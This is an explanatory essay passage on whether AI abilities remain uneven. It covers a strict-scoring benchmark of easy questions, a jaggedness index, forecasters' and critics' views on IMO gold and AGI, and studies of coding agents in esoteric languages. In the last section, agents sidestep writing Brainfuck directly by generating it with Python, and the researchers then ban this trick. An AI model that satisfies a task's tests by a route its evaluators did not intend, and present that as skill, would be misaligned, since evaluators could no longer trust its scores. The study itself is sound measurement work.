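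The main measure, family pass⁴, gives a model credit for a family of four related prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly in all four attempts, for 16 right answers in total, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A looser measure, family pass@4, gives credit for success within four tries.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, and all five scored 100% on the looser measure. On the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

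Small error rates compound quickly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The strict measure needs 16 right answers, which the same model would get about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), so it is a coincidence that 88.5% is close to the top five's average.

The top models did much better than 61%, so their errors must cluster in certain families rather than occur independently. At least 14% of families must contain some errors, and if the overall error rate is 3%, the models get at most about a fifth of the answers in those families wrong. A typical weak spot is therefore a question that a model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong. Asking again will often fix the answer, but the user has no easy way to know which questions to ask again.

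Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts to expose failures. In May and June 2026 they tried candidate seed questions four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only the questions that at least one model got wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore overstate how often models fail at simple questions in general. A newer model could also score higher than one of those five without being better, because some of the original errors were bad luck and would not recur on a second test.

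People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters got each seed question right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher, although their figures cover the variants as well as the seeds. If people's errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since people also tend to miss particular questions. Still, the models' strict scores are imperfect but not clearly worse than human performance.

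Most of the remaining failures are errors in visual perception, which account for 73% of the wrong answers. By comparison, 79 of the 136 families, or 58%, include images. According to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

Extra thinking time helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which fits what Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found with early reasoning models. If a model misreads an image, reasoning for longer gives it no new information to check. General carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the remaining failures. The pattern also fits Ethan Mollick's view that simple errors no longer define jaggedness.

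### Can one number show the gap closing?

A model that fails fewer simple tasks may still be just as jagged, because its strongest abilities may have improved just as fast. Morris and colleagues offer a jaggedness index for comparing the two and work through an example with two Google models. The index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which measure how many human standard deviations the model is from the human average on each task. It limits z-scores to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result does not swamp the rest.

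The example uses the 2025 AIME and the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. People averaged 6.24 correct answers on the AIME's 15 questions, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On the grid puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's score of 41% gives it a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, the index is half the difference between the z-scores.

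| Model | AIME z-score | ARC-AGI-1 z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model's abilities seem much more even. It went from below the human average to above it on the grid puzzles, while its lead in mathematics grew only a little. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and it cannot show that the gap between models' strengths and weaknesses narrowed.

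Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and replacing the grid puzzles with line crossings or mug counting could give a quite different one. The human baselines also come from different groups, strong math students for the AIME and more ordinary people for the grid puzzles. If the math baseline were ordinary adults, both models' math scores would probably reach the limit of 3, making the index about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

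The tests also have maximum scores, which is a more serious problem for any claim about a trend. On the AIME, a very good high school student and a model capable of far harder mathematics can both get 15 out of 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already so close to full marks that its AIME z-score could rise by only 0.51, while its z-score on the grid puzzles could rise by 2.59. Once both scores were improving, the index was almost certain to fall. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests can measure.

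The same caution applies to the unpuzzles. The gap between puzzle and unpuzzle scores was 56 points for GPT-4o and 13 for o3. But GPT-4o's score could rise by only 25 points on the puzzles, compared with 80 on the unpuzzles, so the gap was likely to narrow somewhat whatever happened to the underlying abilities. Still, o3 answered far more of the easy unpuzzles correctly, 74% compared with GPT-4o's 20%, and that improvement does not depend on the gap.

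## Who changed their minds, judged by forecasts and public statements

Probabilities written down in advance are a better record of what people expected than their later recollections, because people easily persuade themselves after a surprising result that they saw it coming. Some of the probabilities given for AI winning IMO gold date back to 2022.

### Forecasts made in 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

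| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The forecasters expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which probably explains all four AI misses, so the misses count for less than four separate mistakes.

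AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also estimated the probability that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano said 8%, with 4% for solving the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records their forecasts and the terms Christiano later set out. An AI built before the contest had to fully solve enough problems for gold, within 4.5 hours a day, and submit a single proof for each. The July 2025 results fit those terms.

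An event with a probability of 8% happens about one time in twelve, so one medal is not enough to conclude that 8% was a bad forecast. The medal still favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of at least two (16% divided by 8%), and over the superforecasters' by a factor of about seven.

Christiano says he first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. No AI result had come out in between, and he attributed the change to having overestimated how hard tasks in his own field are. If an AI did win gold, he expected it to be a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low cutoff. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems that need a special trick. Language models won gold, contrary to his expectation, but they missed problem 6, a very hard combinatorics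 problem, which is consistent with his doubts about them.

None of these questions covered simple tasks. Someone who gave gold a 2% chance could still have been right that models would keep miscounting crossed lines. The medals are evidence against the assumption that AI had to master easy things before olympiad problems, but these records don't show that the forecasters assumed this. A good short-term forecast is also weak evidence of a person's wider views. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

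### Skeptics after the medals

Public statements are a more selective record, because people who quietly change their minds leave no trace, and those who comment on every new model often have a reputation or a company to protect. Even a headline may not be the writer's own. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that The Yale Review chose that title for her essay, which she had wanted to call "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". Changing one's mind about what AI can do, or how soon, is also different from changing one's mind about what its failures mean.

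Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has changed his mind a lot about how well AI systems can do mathematics, but very little about whether their methods will work on other kinds of problems. Days after the medals, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025). They called the performance "awfully impressive". But neither company had explained why its system beat earlier ones, so Marcus and Davis saw little reason to assume that the methods would work elsewhere. They also doubted that OpenAI's system was a standard language model, because its proofs read like a mathematician muttering reassurances to himself.

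Davis and Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of at least moderate importance on its own, in 1996. They were right about the deadline, because the year ended around the middle of 2026, when models still often claimed to prove false statements. But OpenAI released hundreds of new results that October, so Schmidt's prediction was too optimistic by a few months, but hardly a fantasy.

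By September 2026, Marcus was calling OpenAI's new model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He also felt vindicated, because the model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar game worlds as it explored them, and he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed such models of the world. He expected GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks.

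Two months later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it was a sign of AGI. Alpöge guided the work for months, and it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have no comparable tools. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize.

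Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and the results since then fit. The comparison between Claude and Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model. Many optimists also accept that progress comes first where answers can be checked, but they disagree with Marcus about whether other fields will follow.

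Daniel Litt's caution about the Riemann hypothesis was more limited. He said AI might soon overcome the obstacles and gave no date or probability, so the proof does not refute him. In the post Willison (2025) quotes, Litt also suggested that many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing many ordinary jobs. That AI has overcome them in mathematics is therefore some reason to expect progress in those jobs too. The reason is weaker where success is hard to score, since few jobs have a tool like Lean to check the work.

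François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, revised his view of AI's capabilities before the 2025 Olympiad. In December 2024 he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison 2024). He still took o3's failures on very easy tasks as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. In ARC Prize's announcement, he proposed that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

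Chollet's next large revision came in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in small game worlds without explaining the rules or the goal. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7%, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and that he moved his AGI forecast earlier.

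The score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's own harness. Even the lower score is a large jump. But AI has not passed Chollet's test from 2024, because Google DeepMind could still assemble Humanity's First Exam from simple questions that models sometimes missed.

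Mitchell, like Marcus, acknowledges the achievements but hasn't changed her view of the failures. Her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, mentions the IMO gold medals but says that the "puzzling, unhumanlike failures" have not gone away. She infers from these failures that whatever internal models of the world AI systems may have, "those internal models are not like ours." One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, so he has 190. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models perform much worse.

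Most of Mitchell's examples involve older models, and she does not say how often current ones fail. Simple failures have "not gone away", but that would be true even if they had become a hundred times rarer. Her argument about jobs depends less on the error rate. She notes that benchmarks test separate tasks, while most jobs require people to see how tasks relate and to adapt when circumstances change.

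### Optimists and people in between

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, has kept nearly the same label but changed what he means by it. In April 2025 he wrote that o3 and Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in many areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to tell where they could trust AI (quoted in Willison, 2025).

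In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He writes that jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and that the remaining gaps concern taste and judgment. When he asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, he found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of his pointing it out, but it had noticed none of them itself.

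Mollick did change his view, though he based the change on a handful of projects that he chose, with early access to the model. Simple errors have become rare but still occur, as Fable 5.2's imperfect score on the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam shows.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now expects AGI sooner than he did in 2025. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that he put it five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 by October. The article attributes the change partly to AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own. In April 2026 he still listed missing abilities, including learning continually from experience, and the article also mentions AI's familiar errors in elementary logic. Hassabis does not think AGI can arrive while these gaps remain, but he now expects them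 to close sooner. He has also acknowledged speaking more urgently so that governments and economists take the prospect seriously, which makes his public forecasts a less direct guide to what he privately expects.

His co-founder Shane Legg disagreed when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after GPT-6 Astra's release that AGI had arrived. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reports an interview in which Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. In the same interview he kept to his long-standing forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. By late November he had raised it to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

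### Will the gaps fill in?

Toner argued in October 2025 that AI might stay jagged for a long time. She gave four reasons:

1. Some tasks are hard to score. Planning a child's summer means juggling camps, reviews and friends' plans. It takes no great intellect, but nobody has a good reward signal for training a model to do it.
2. Some tasks depend on knowledge that is hard to hand over. A programmer can paste code into a model. Toner's colleague who manages grants at Georgetown has to deal with several awkward websites and outdated guidance, and know whom to call when something goes wrong.
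3. Some settings have adversaries. Nobody tries to trick a scientist's AI assistant, but criminals and hostile armies will attack other systems.
4. Some work is physical. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds and rebuilds his own equipment, and one piece had a takeout container taped to it.

Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things and could be very disruptive soon. She argues that its abilities will arrive unevenly, with gaps long enough to matter.

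The opposing view is that AI will soon do AI research and then fix its own weaknesses, and Toner says this might be right. Such a system could find a weak spot, invent practice tasks and a way to score them, and train a better model. That is a plausible answer to her first reason, since finding a reward signal is a research problem, but it is less convincing for the others. A brilliant AI researcher would still need access to Georgetown's websites, attackers would have better AI too, and laboratory work takes time.

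Agents can already collect some of the knowledge they need. When Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business, it read agendas from 201 city and county governments to find upcoming park and water projects for sales representatives. But those agendas were public, and Mollick stopped the experiment before the model had to win any customers.

### A test with obscure programming languages

Another explanation for the gaps is that models are weak wherever they have had little training. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with programming languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has only eight commands; Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks; and Shakespeare programs look like play scripts. For each language, five models received the documentation and 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. A program had to pass all six of its tests.

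In the follow-up study *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same problems in four of the languages. This time the models could edit files, run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers. The table shows the best score in the first study and two models' scores in the second.

| Language | GitHub projects | Best score, first study | GPT-5.4 with tools | Claude Opus 4.6 with tools |
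|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

The first study shows that skill in Python does not automatically carry over to the five languages tested. Three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. But the study cannot isolate the effect of limited training data, because the languages' inventors made them awkward on purpose. The number of GitHub projects in each language is also a poor predictor of scores. Models did best on Befunge-98, which has fewer projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace.

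With tools, the strongest models mostly avoided the weakness instead of overcoming it. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program directly and failed, then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this trick, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4's score of 36% was still far above the first study's 6.2%, so running code and correcting mistakes helped even without the trick.

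Weaker models needed more than an explanation of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of it, but 64 when it also had ready-made code for generating programs. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. These results support the optimists' view that a capable model can work around gaps in its training. They also fit Toner's first reason for doubt, because programmers have tools that show at once whether a program runs, and no comparable tool exists for checking a plan for a child's summer.
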